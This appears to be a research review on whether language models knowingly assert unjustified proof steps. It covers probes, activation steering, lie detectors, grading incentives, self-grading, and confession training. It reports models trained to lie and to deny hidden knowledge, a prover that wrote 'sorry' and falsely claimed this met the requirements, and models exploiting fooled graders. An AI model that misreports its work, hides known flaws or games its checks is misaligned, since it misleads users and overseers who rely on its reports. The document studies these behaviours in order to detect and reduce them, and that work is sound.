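A probe alone can't show whether a readable signal means the model knows. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used probes to read a model's beliefs as it chose between options. When the model was undecided, it might have had the wrong belief, or the right belief about options that were almost equally good. The paper concludes that probes don't reveal whether the belief has any causal role in the model's predictions.

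Studies of early answers get closer to answering this question, because the early answer can sometimes be tested in other ways. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers estimated the model's final answer in three ways. A probe read the hidden states, a prompt forced the model to answer at once, and another language model guessed the answer from the text so far.

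On easier questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often gave the model's final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. The forced answers show that the model could already put its conclusion into words. On harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Goodfire calls the early-answer pattern "performative" reasoning but says it isn't accusing the models of deception.

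A request for a proof states the conclusion, so a model has it before writing any steps, however hard the theorem is. It may therefore write steps towards that conclusion even on problems where it would otherwise have to reason its way to an answer. However, these experiments decoded which option a model would choose and didn't test whether it registered a flaw in any step.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, changed an early answer and watched what happened to the reasoning. They used five small models that developers had trained to follow instructions, on two-option tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. First they took the hidden states just before the reasoning began and found the direction *w* from the average for one answer to the average for the other. Then, at every token the model wrote, they replaced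 the hidden state *x* with

*x* + α*w*,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. This flipped correct answers in more than half of cases, and it worked better than pushes of equal size in unrelated directions.

The reasoning behind the flipped answers went wrong in two main ways. For example, the test sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible because Mbappé plays football. A model pushed towards "implausible" might claim that he plays basketball, which is a false premise. Or it might correctly say that he is a footballer and that "studs up" describes a tackle, then conclude that the sentence is implausible. In the second case, the premises are true but the final step is invalid, because something other than the premises fixed the conclusion.

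This could produce bluffing in proofs without the model knowing about the error. If the model has already fixed on a conclusion, it may write "so" before it even when the earlier steps don't support it. However, the researchers kept pushing until the answer was complete, so they may have changed the final answer directly. In that case, the unsupported conclusion isn't evidence that an early belief survived the reasoning. A third kind of output, with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, also became more common as the push got stronger.

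The results carry over only weakly to reasoning models. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes had some success at predicting the answer early, but steering rarely changed that answer. The early signal was also weakest on logical deduction, the task most like proof, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.88. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer while writing on that task.

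Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much each written step affects the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and checked how the model's confidence in its answer changed, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those steps altered as well. The score for a step is the average size of the two changes. Suppose altering a step lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.3 to 0.1 when they are also altered. The step's score is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

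On AIME problems, only 6.4% of one Qwen-2.5 model's steps scored above 0.3 for their effect on the result, and the average score was about 0.03. The researchers call steps with little effect "decorative". Some self-checking steps were decorative too, since about 12% of the Qwen model's and 21% of a Nemotron model's scored below 0.005. So a model can write a phrase like "let me verify this" without the check affecting the result much.

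If the answer doesn't depend on a step, the model has less need to get that step right, which fits with the model being indifferent to errors there. But this measure is hard to apply to proofs. Many proof steps contain no numbers to alter, and the conclusion is given in advance, so changing a step may not change the conclusion even when the argument depends on that step. It would be better to measure the effect on the model's later steps, or on its verdict on whether the proof is complete.

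The causal evidence is stronger for deliberate falsehoods. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to lie about facts it normally got right. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced the rate of false answers to about the model's ordinary error rate. The model evidently still had the correct answers, and a specific mechanism was keeping them out of its output.

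A similar result for proofs would strongly support premise 3. If disabling a few components made a model stop writing "clearly" at a faulty step and admit the gap, the relevant information would have been in the model all along. But the heads in this experiment may only carry out an instruction to lie. A user who asks for a proof gives no such instruction, so an ordinary bluff may involve different components or none in particular. The patching experiments on VAIR don't provide the missing evidence, because they replaced all the information at the answer, not just a signal of invalidity.

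### Could the model have reported the problem?

Models are fairly good at recognising some of their own falsehoods. Researchers at Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not. The average AUROC was 0.82, or 0.88 with their best technique. The tests included lies the researchers had trained the models to tell. In such cases the model can report the falsehood when asked, and premise 4 is at least plausible.

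A model's later report doesn't prove that it had made the same judgement earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number several turns later. If the temperature is 0 until that question, the hidden states up to that point are the same in every repetition of the game. With a higher temperature for the final reply, the model may answer 7 in one game and 3 in another, even though it can't have chosen different numbers beforehand.

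The same objection applies when a model recognises an error in a separate chat, because asking about a proof step may create the judgement it seems to reveal. Researchers could reduce this problem by finding a signal at the step itself, before any question is asked, and then asking about the step both with the signal intact and with it removed. If removing the signal stops the model from marking the step as doubtful, the later report depends on something already present when the model wrote the step.

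### Was the assertion made in spite of the doubt?

Shkolnikov also describes a system that generates a statement by tossing two coins. One decides whether it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the statement is that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks deceitful, but the two tosses are independent.

A model that writes "therefore" equally often at valid and invalid steps will produce many confident errors. A probe may flag some of them, but nothing connects the flaw to the confident wording. To find a connection, researchers would have to compare how often the model hedges at steps where it registers a flaw and at comparable steps where it doesn't.

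Random token sampling is another complication. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to "this still needs proof" and 40% to "therefore". It will write "therefore" in about two runs out of five, even though the admission was more probable. Checking those probabilities, or generating the step many times, would distinguish this case from one in which the false assertion is consistently more probable.

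Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also requires an intent to mislead to achieve some objective. He suggests testing whether a model favours a falsehood mainly when it brings an advantage. Knowing misreport is a weaker charge that doesn't require this intent. Still, if a model hid gaps only when doing so improved its grade, that would be good evidence that information about the gaps was available to shape its wording.

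### Four explanations for the same gap

When a probe flags a step that the model asserts, there are four main explanations, and each fits some of the evidence.

The evidence that a model is knowingly misreporting is most convincing when a separate source confirms what it believes. Cooney and colleagues trained reasoning models to hide things, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told her that it had no information about her gender. So a reasoning model can hold a belief, use it and deny it in the same reply, at least after training to do so. In a proof, a model would be knowingly misreporting if it presented a step as justified while internally representing its reasons as insufficient, even if it thought the conclusion was true.

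If the ignorance explanation is right, the probe reads information that the model never uses. For example, the probe may have learned from its labels that steps citing a theorem without stating its conditions are usually invalid. This explanation is most plausible at research level, where some errors concern topics that the model hasn't learned well.

A third possibility is that the probe is only better calibrated than the model's answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate on all three. On two of the sets, however, the probe was rarely confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. The probes gained mostly by being better calibrated on uncertain answers. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 52% and a probe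 gives it 48%, the probe is scored as right even though both are highly uncertain.

The third set, of true and false claims, did contain a significant number of confident disagreements. GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate there, about the same as guessing, while the probe reached 71.0%. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed this result. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples. When the researchers gave GPT2-XL similar training, its answers became more accurate than the probe on two sets of questions and slightly less accurate on the third. Part of the gap between the probe and the model's answers may therefore come from the probe's additional training.

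For proofs, the most relevant evidence for this explanation is that the correctness probe rated most of a Qwen3 model's wrong answers as more likely right than wrong.

A well-calibrated model can still express too much confidence in what it writes. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as fact, readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. This matters more in a proof, because ten independent steps that are each 70% likely to be valid have only about a 3% chance of all being valid.

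DeVilling's own explanation is that models are indifferent to truth. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. Without attributing intentions to models, DeVilling argues that training on human ratings makes them indifferent in this sense, because it rewards them for sounding helpful and confident.

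This fits the way models write "clearly" at the hardest point of a proof. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model whose reward is indifferent to validity might likewise learn to track it, because doing so helps the model write proofs that graders accept. DeVilling's case is mainly conceptual, so experiments still need to test whether a model's wording depends on the validity of its steps.

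Two tests would help tell the explanations apart. Researchers could ask the model to mark its doubtful steps, and they could give it a similar problem with a flaw obvious enough to show clearly in the model's hidden states.

| Explanation | When asked to mark doubtful steps | When it clearly registers a plainer flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing misreport | Marks the faulty step | Still asserts the step unless asked for doubts |
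| Ignorance | Marks it no more often than valid steps | Corrects or withdraws the step |
| Mere calibration | Marks it along with many valid steps of similar difficulty | Corrects or withdraws the step |
| Indifference | Responds in much the same way whatever the step | Still asserts the step |

### Estimating the share of knowing misreports

A probe that detects known errors could, in principle, show how common knowing misreport is without settling any individual case. Suppose every asserted invalid step is either a knowing misreport or an ignorant error, and let *k* be the share of knowing misreports. The probe flags a share *s* of the knowing misreports and a share *f* of the ignorant errors. The share of all asserted invalid steps that it flags is then

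*r* = *ks* + (1 − *k*)*f*,

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

For example, if *r* = 0.45, *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.15 (invented values), then *k* = 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. Out of 1,000 asserted invalid steps, 400 would be knowing misreports and 600 would be ignorant errors. The probe would flag 360 of the first group and 90 of the second, or 450 in total, matching *r*. Counting every flag as a knowing misreport would give 45% instead of 40%, and 90 of the 450 flags would be wrong.

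The estimate is very sensitive to *s* and *f*. If the probe catches only 60% of knowing misreports, the same 45% flag rate gives a *k* of about 0.67. If instead the probe flags 30% of ignorant errors rather than 15%, *k* falls to 0.25.

To measure *s*, researchers need steps that a model asserts despite definitely knowing they are invalid. They could tell a model to write a flawed proof, but lies told on instruction may be easier to detect than other lies. Cooney and colleagues tested this with three detectors that use hidden states or answer probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. The median was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told models to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 when the lying came from training.

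If a detector's balanced accuracy is *B*, its flag rate is 2*B* − 1 higher for lies than for honest statements. This difference is 0.30 at a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and zero at 0.50. If *s* − *f* were also 0.30, the 95% margin of error on *k* would be about 33 percentage points for a sample of 100 asserted invalid steps with *r* near 0.45, even if *s* and *f* were known exactly. If *s* and *f* were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

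Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results with a larger training set and a more complex probe. They used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. These figures make detection look far more promising, but each denial was a short answer to a direct question, and the goal came from deliberate training.

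The 3% false-alarm rate also isn't an estimate of *f*, because it was measured on honest, true statements, whereas *f* is the rate at which the probe flags false steps that the model doesn't recognise as false. Such steps probably occur more often in hard passages, where a probe that responds to difficulty or low confidence will raise more flags. With *r* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.94, *k* is 0.46 if *f* is 0.03, but 0.23 if *f* is 0.30.

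Both rates are hard to measure because researchers must first confirm what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that are detectable in some setting, for example because the model admits them in its reasoning. If these are also the easiest lies for a probe to catch, the measured *s* will be too high and *k* too low.

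The obvious way to measure *f*, using invalid steps that the model endorses however it is asked, could give a lower rate than the one among ordinary errors made from ignorance. This is because some probes follow the model's own verdict and will rarely flag such steps. The estimate of *k* would then be too high. If belief comes in degrees, both rates also depend on how much doubt counts as knowing.

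Indifference breaks the two-way split altogether. If *g* is the share of indifferent assertions and the probe flags a share *i* of them, the equation becomes

*r* = *ks* + *gi* + (1 − *k* − *g*)*f*.

There are now two unknown shares but only one equation. With the first set of invented values and *i* = 0.50, a 45% flag rate fits *k* = 0.40 with no indifferent assertions, as before. It also fits *k* = 0.10 with *g* = 0.64, and *k* = 0 with *g* = 0.86. A probe could therefore flag almost half of a model's bluffs even if none of them were knowing misreports.

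To narrow this down, researchers would need a second measurement that separates knowing misreport from indifference, such as how often the model marks the faulty step when the prompt invites it to. That would give them a second equation, but they would also have to estimate how often the model marks the step in cases of knowing misreport and in cases of indifference, again using proof steps for which they already know what the model believed.

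## Why would training leave the gap, and what narrows it?

Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models when a grader scores their attempts highly. If admitting a failed proof earns no reward, a model does best by always presenting its proof as finished, whatever its hidden states contain. This could explain why a model asserts a step despite an internal signal that the step is wrong, but it doesn't show that the signal exists. Several remedies give models a reason to admit failure. In the one most relevant to proofs, a model was trained to grade its own work and learned to pick out its better proofs, but that result doesn't measure how often it still makes false claims.

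### When asserting pays

Suppose a model has attempted a proof and can either present it as complete or admit that it failed. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1, while a rejected proof and an admission of failure both earn 0. If the grader accepts the proof with probability *p*, presenting it earns *p* on average, which is better than admitting failure whenever *p* is above zero. To maximize its reward, a model should therefore present a proof with a 1% chance of acceptance as firmly as one with a 99% chance.

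A penalty changes this. If a rejected proof costs *c*, asserting earns

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is better than the 0 for an admission only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

For *c* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and for *c* = 3 it is 0.75. The rules for First Proof's third batch create a threshold of this kind, because a wrong solution could score below zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about tests in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a grader awards only 1 or 0 and gives every form of "I don't know" a 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because at least one response has some chance of scoring 1 whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They compare guessing under these rules to students' bluffing on written exams. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of grading, and the tenth may still score "I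 don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors.

This argument about incentives shows what a model would gain by bluffing, but not that any particular model learned to bluff for this reason.

### What the incentive leaves open

If two models reach the same dead end in a proof and both write "therefore", they earn the same reward, even if only one of them detects that its key lemma is unproved. So the incentive is compatible with a model knowingly misreporting the lemma as proved, not knowing that it is unproved, or being indifferent to whether it is proved.

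A signal that a step is wrong is useful while the model can still repair the step, because a repair raises *p*. If the model can't repair it and the reward gives nothing for admitting the error, the signal is no longer useful. Training could therefore strengthen the signal, as Zhang and colleagues suspect it does in reasoning models, without making the model word its final proof less confidently when a step is wrong.

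Some confident errors would occur without any grading. A model first learns to reproduce a large body of text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this stage alone can produce falsehoods. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a plausible output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. With V as the set of valid outputs, they prove that

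error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong. The misclassification rate is how often the classifier fails on an equal mix of valid text and random errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration expected to be small after this stage. To take invented numbers, if the misclassification rate is 20%, |V|/|E| is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, then the error rate is at least 37%.

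No pattern in the training data helps a model work out a birthday it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. A false lemma on an unfamiliar research topic may come from much the same ignorance. Their theorem is about the model's output probabilities, though, so a probe on its hidden states might still separate true statements from false ones better than those probabilities do.

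### Three kinds of feedback

The simple derivation treats an admission as giving up on the whole proof. A model can also flag one gap and carry on, and what that earns depends on the grader:

| Feedback | Unproved step, asserted, with a true conclusion | The same step, marked as unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | Full reward if the answer is right | Full reward if the answer is right |
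| Formal checker | No reward | No reward |
| Grader of prose proofs | Depends on whether the grader notices | Depends on the marking scheme |

When training rewards only the final answer, the argument doesn't affect the reward. The invalid proof about odd numbers from the first section would earn full marks with or without the words "I have not proved this for every *n*". Such a reward discourages a model from withholding an answer, but it neither rewards nor punishes admitting that a step is unproved. It therefore favours indifference to whether steps are justified, and the model's wording can follow habits from the training text, where "it follows that" is common and admitted gaps are rare.

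*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to accept wrong ones, even those with obvious logical flaws. Final-answer rewards therefore probably also leave models unaware of many proof errors.

### What a formal checker rewards

A formal checker removes the reward for bluffing inside the formal proof, because it never accepts an invalid step. However, a proof that admits a gap gets no reward either, and the checker doesn't evaluate any prose that comes with the code.

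*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests models on algebra problems that require proofs in Lean, and its check rejects any proof that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. The eight symmetries of a square form a group, and one problem requires a proof that the structure-preserving rearrangements of this group form a group with the same structure. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean, stated the theorem and wrote "sorry" in place of the proof. It then wrote that this was "admittedly cheating" but matched the requirements of the problem, which was false because the check would reject it.

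Jiang and colleagues describe this as conscious cheating. The model identified the gap in its own text, which is better evidence that it registered the gap than a probe score would be. But the case isn't clearly a bluff, because "sorry" shows anyone who reads the code that the proof is missing. It is also a single example, so it can't show how often this happens.

A gap in a proof is easier to hide in prose than in Lean. On another problem, DeepSeek-V3, a general model built on the same base, had to show that the polynomial *xⁱ* − *yʲ* generates a prime ideal when *i* and *j* have no common factor. The hard part is proving that the polynomial can't be factored. V3 called this "a known result from algebra" and gave no proof. Lean would have required either a proof or a theorem from its library.

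Training with a formal checker gave DeepSeek's specialised prover no visible gain in prose reasoning over V3. Experts marked the natural-language reasoning that the prover, V3 and R1 produced before or alongside their Lean code for 100 graduate-level problems. The prover's reasoning was correct on 39% of them, V3's on 40% and R1's on 71%. Asking for Lean code also lowers the quality of the prose, at least for R1, which did better when it had to write only a natural-language proof.

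These figures measure accuracy rather than candour. Jiang and colleagues suspect that specialised training may have weakened the prover's ability to find and repair its own mistakes, but they leave the cause open. In one attempt, the prover wrote "But this is still not correct", switched to another argument, and later returned to the first. Someone counting admissions of error would score that sentence as honest self-criticism, even though the prover hadn't identified what was wrong.

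To test directly whether rewards from Lean make a model more candid, researchers could take two copies of one model and train only one of them with those rewards. Both copies would then write prose proofs of the same theorems, and experts would count how many real gaps each copy marked. The experts would also need to count the sound steps each copy marked, since a model could catch more gaps by marking every step.

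### Graders that read prose

A grader of natural-language proofs can reward an admission, which the other two kinds of feedback can't, but it may also accept a flawed proof, with probability *b*. A model that is certain its proof is flawed therefore still has a chance *p* = *b* of having it accepted, so it gains by asserting the proof unless the penalty is greater than *b*/(1 − *b*).

GPT-5.4 accepted more than 20% of the flawed research proofs in Sun's test when it read each one whole. If the grader's acceptance rate for flawed proofs, *b*, is 0.2, a model gains by hiding a known flaw when the penalty for rejection is below 0.25. A penalty of 3 would remove that incentive unless the grader accepted more than three-quarters of flawed proofs. But no penalty can discourage an error that the grader always misses, because every confident write-up of it earns full marks.

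Improving the grader changes which errors lose marks, while increasing the penalty changes how sure a model should be before it asserts a proof.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a mistake and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 75%. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the earlier formula solved for *c*. They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Researchers could vary the threshold and check whether the model withholds answers when it should. The proposal is about how to score tests, and they say that existing models may or may not behave this way.

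A training reward could also ask for a number. Suppose the model submits a proof with a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and let *y* be 1 if the grader accepts the proof and 0 if not. One possible reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A proof stated with full confidence earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong proof with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The average reward is highest, at *p*², when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the proof is correct. At *p* = 0.3, honest reporting earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.4.

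This reward directly affects what the model states, but it may also affect the model's internal signals. Suppose half of a model's proofs have a 90% chance of acceptance and half have a 30% chance. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always stating 60%, for an average reward of 0.36. A model that states 90% for one half and 30% for the other gets an average of 0.45, although its proofs are no better. Training would therefore favour any internal signal that helps separate the two groups.

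We can't tell from this arithmetic how much less a real model would bluff. A single confidence score for a whole proof also leaves the reader to find the gap. A score for each step would be more useful, but someone would have to label the steps.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

When Shao and colleagues asked their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could fix problems that others pointed out, so it had some ability to deal with flaws that it didn't report.

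Training began with the verifier, a language model that reads a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Experts scored a sample of proofs by the same standard, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

The verifier could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason, just as a solver can reach a right answer by flawed reasoning. The researchers therefore trained another model, a checker, to judge whether the faults the verifier reported were real, and included its judgement in the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs, as rated by the checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. Some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to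 satisfy the checker.

The generator then had to produce a proof followed by its own analysis and score. If the response followed the required format, its reward was

0.76*s* + 0.24*m*(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's score for itself and *m* is the quality of its self-analysis. With a perfect analysis (*m* = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
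|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model honestly assesses it as flawed, and nothing if the model claims it is correct. A correct proof still earns far more, so a model can't do well by submitting bad proofs and admitting they are flawed.

However, a model doesn't need to be very confident for this reward to favor claiming that a proof is complete. Suppose the verifier will give a proof either 1, with probability *p*, or 0. Claiming 1 earns *p* on average, while claiming 0 earns 0.24 + 0.52*p*. Claiming 1, meaning that the proof is complete, is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.5, the same threshold as a penalty of 1 in the first derivation. A model that followed this incentive would call a proof complete and rigorous even if it had only a 60% chance of being right. Using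 a squared distance instead would give middling scores a higher expected reward in uncertain cases.

The prompt also described the worst response as a wrong solution that the generator either lies about or calls correct "without careful error checking". The reward does not distinguish the lie, which is a knowing misreport, from the unchecked claim, which is close to indifference, because a false claim scores 0 either way.

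The researchers tested the trained generator on 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. For each problem, it made 32 separate attempts, revising each one until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit. The proofs it scored highest were significantly better than the average attempt. Because this compares proofs of the same problem, the generator couldn't have succeeded just by recognising which problems were hard. The verifier that had supplied the generator's rewards also judged these proofs, so part of its success may come from agreeing with the verifier's mistakes.

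Experts graded the final proofs for three contests, which the model produced through a longer search with many attempts and checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues report that on problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. That is the desired behaviour, but "typically" isn't a rate, and counting false claims before and after the training would give better evidence about bluffing.

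Training a model to grade its own proofs probably changes both how well it detects errors and whether it reports them. The generator started from a trained verifier, so it had learned to find flaws before it learned to report them. Probing the model before and after self-grading training could separate the two effects. If the probe's AUROC on asserted invalid steps stayed the same while the model admitted more errors, the training would have changed mainly the reporting.

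Some errors would survive because, in the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no valid fault. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgements, but if every check missed a flaw, the generator would still get full marks for claiming the proof was correct.

### Separate reports of shortcuts

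OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a second response that reports whether its main answer broke any instructions or took shortcuts. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

Because the confession is rewarded separately, a model loses no reward by admitting a fault. If a bluffed proof earns 1 and an honest confession earns *h*, a model that bluffs and then confesses receives 1 + *h*. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. Confessions don't discourage bluffing, since the reward for the bluff is unchanged. OpenAI likewise says that they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

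In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It wrote the letter anyway and labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although some counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement. The false labels resemble the phrase "after careful examination" in a proof that examines one case, since both suggest more checking than the response supports.

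Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all responses, not just of violations. The share of violations it failed to confess would then be about 9% if it broke its instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. For proofs, confessions could therefore expose many knowing misreports but would do little about errors the model hasn't noticed. Most of the tests covered failures like breaking instructions or exploiting graders, which are easier to recognise than a false lemma, so a figure as low as 4.4% would be surprising for proofs.

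OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that could be fooled. The apparent accuracy of the model's main answers rose while their true accuracy fell, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. With such a judge, it may be easier for a model to report an exploit than to invent a convincing excuse. The method acts on what the model says, and because a confession comes after the answer, it has the same weakness as any later report.

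### Acting on the signal from outside

Software can also use a probe to decide which steps to withhold or mark as doubtful. This changes what the reader sees, but not the model's internal signals or what it writes. Early stopping on short answers uses the same kind of score to accept promising answers rather than block bad ones.

Whether it helps depends on the cost of an error. Take the invented probe from earlier in the report, which flags 70 of 100 invalid steps and 180 of 900 valid ones. Let a valid asserted step earn 1, an invalid asserted step cost *c* and a marked step earn 0:

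- Asserting every step earns 900 − 100*c*.
- Marking the flagged steps earns 720 − 30*c*.

Marking is better only if *c* is above about 2.6. At *c* = 3, marking raises the total from 600 to 630, a small gain for a fairly good probe. The threshold rule gives the same cutoff, because 72% of the flagged steps are valid and *c*/(1 + *c*) reaches 0.72 when *c* is about 2.6.

A simple cut-off at 0.5 would also have let through most of the wrong short answers in Subhnil and colleagues' study. Training a model to decline similarly worked poorly on familiar-sounding errors in Cheang and colleagues' tests.

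A strong signal may also have little effect on whether the model expresses doubt. Suppose one direction in the hidden states tracks whether a step is justified and another controls whether the model expresses doubt. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2, moving the hidden state 10 units along the first direction moves it only 2 units along the second. A probe could read the first direction almost perfectly while the model still asserted unjustified steps. Strengthening the signal would then help less than training the model to use it. Using the probe's score as the training reward is risky because the model may learn to produce hidden states that score well without producing better steps, which makes the probe less informative.

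### 722 manuscripts for comparison

Researchers could use a large set of recent proofs to study how a model words arguments that nobody has fully checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the project's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

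OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

For each result with a Lean version, researchers could look for places where formalising the proof meant correcting the prose or supplying a missing argument, then check whether the prose had marked any doubt there. For the manuscripts without Lean versions, expert readers would need to find the gaps and could then apply the same test. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof of every argument, so it has no unformalised group to compare.

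The two groups of manuscripts aren't a fair test of whether Lean made the writing more careful. The arguments that were easy to formalise may also have been the soundest, which could explain any extra errors in the other group. People also edited at least one of the manuscripts for readability. Outside researchers can't compare the model's wording with its hidden states because the model is unreleased.

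The lack of published failures is a bigger problem for studying bluffing. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve. If the release included the model's attempts, researchers could count how many contained an admission that the model had no proof.
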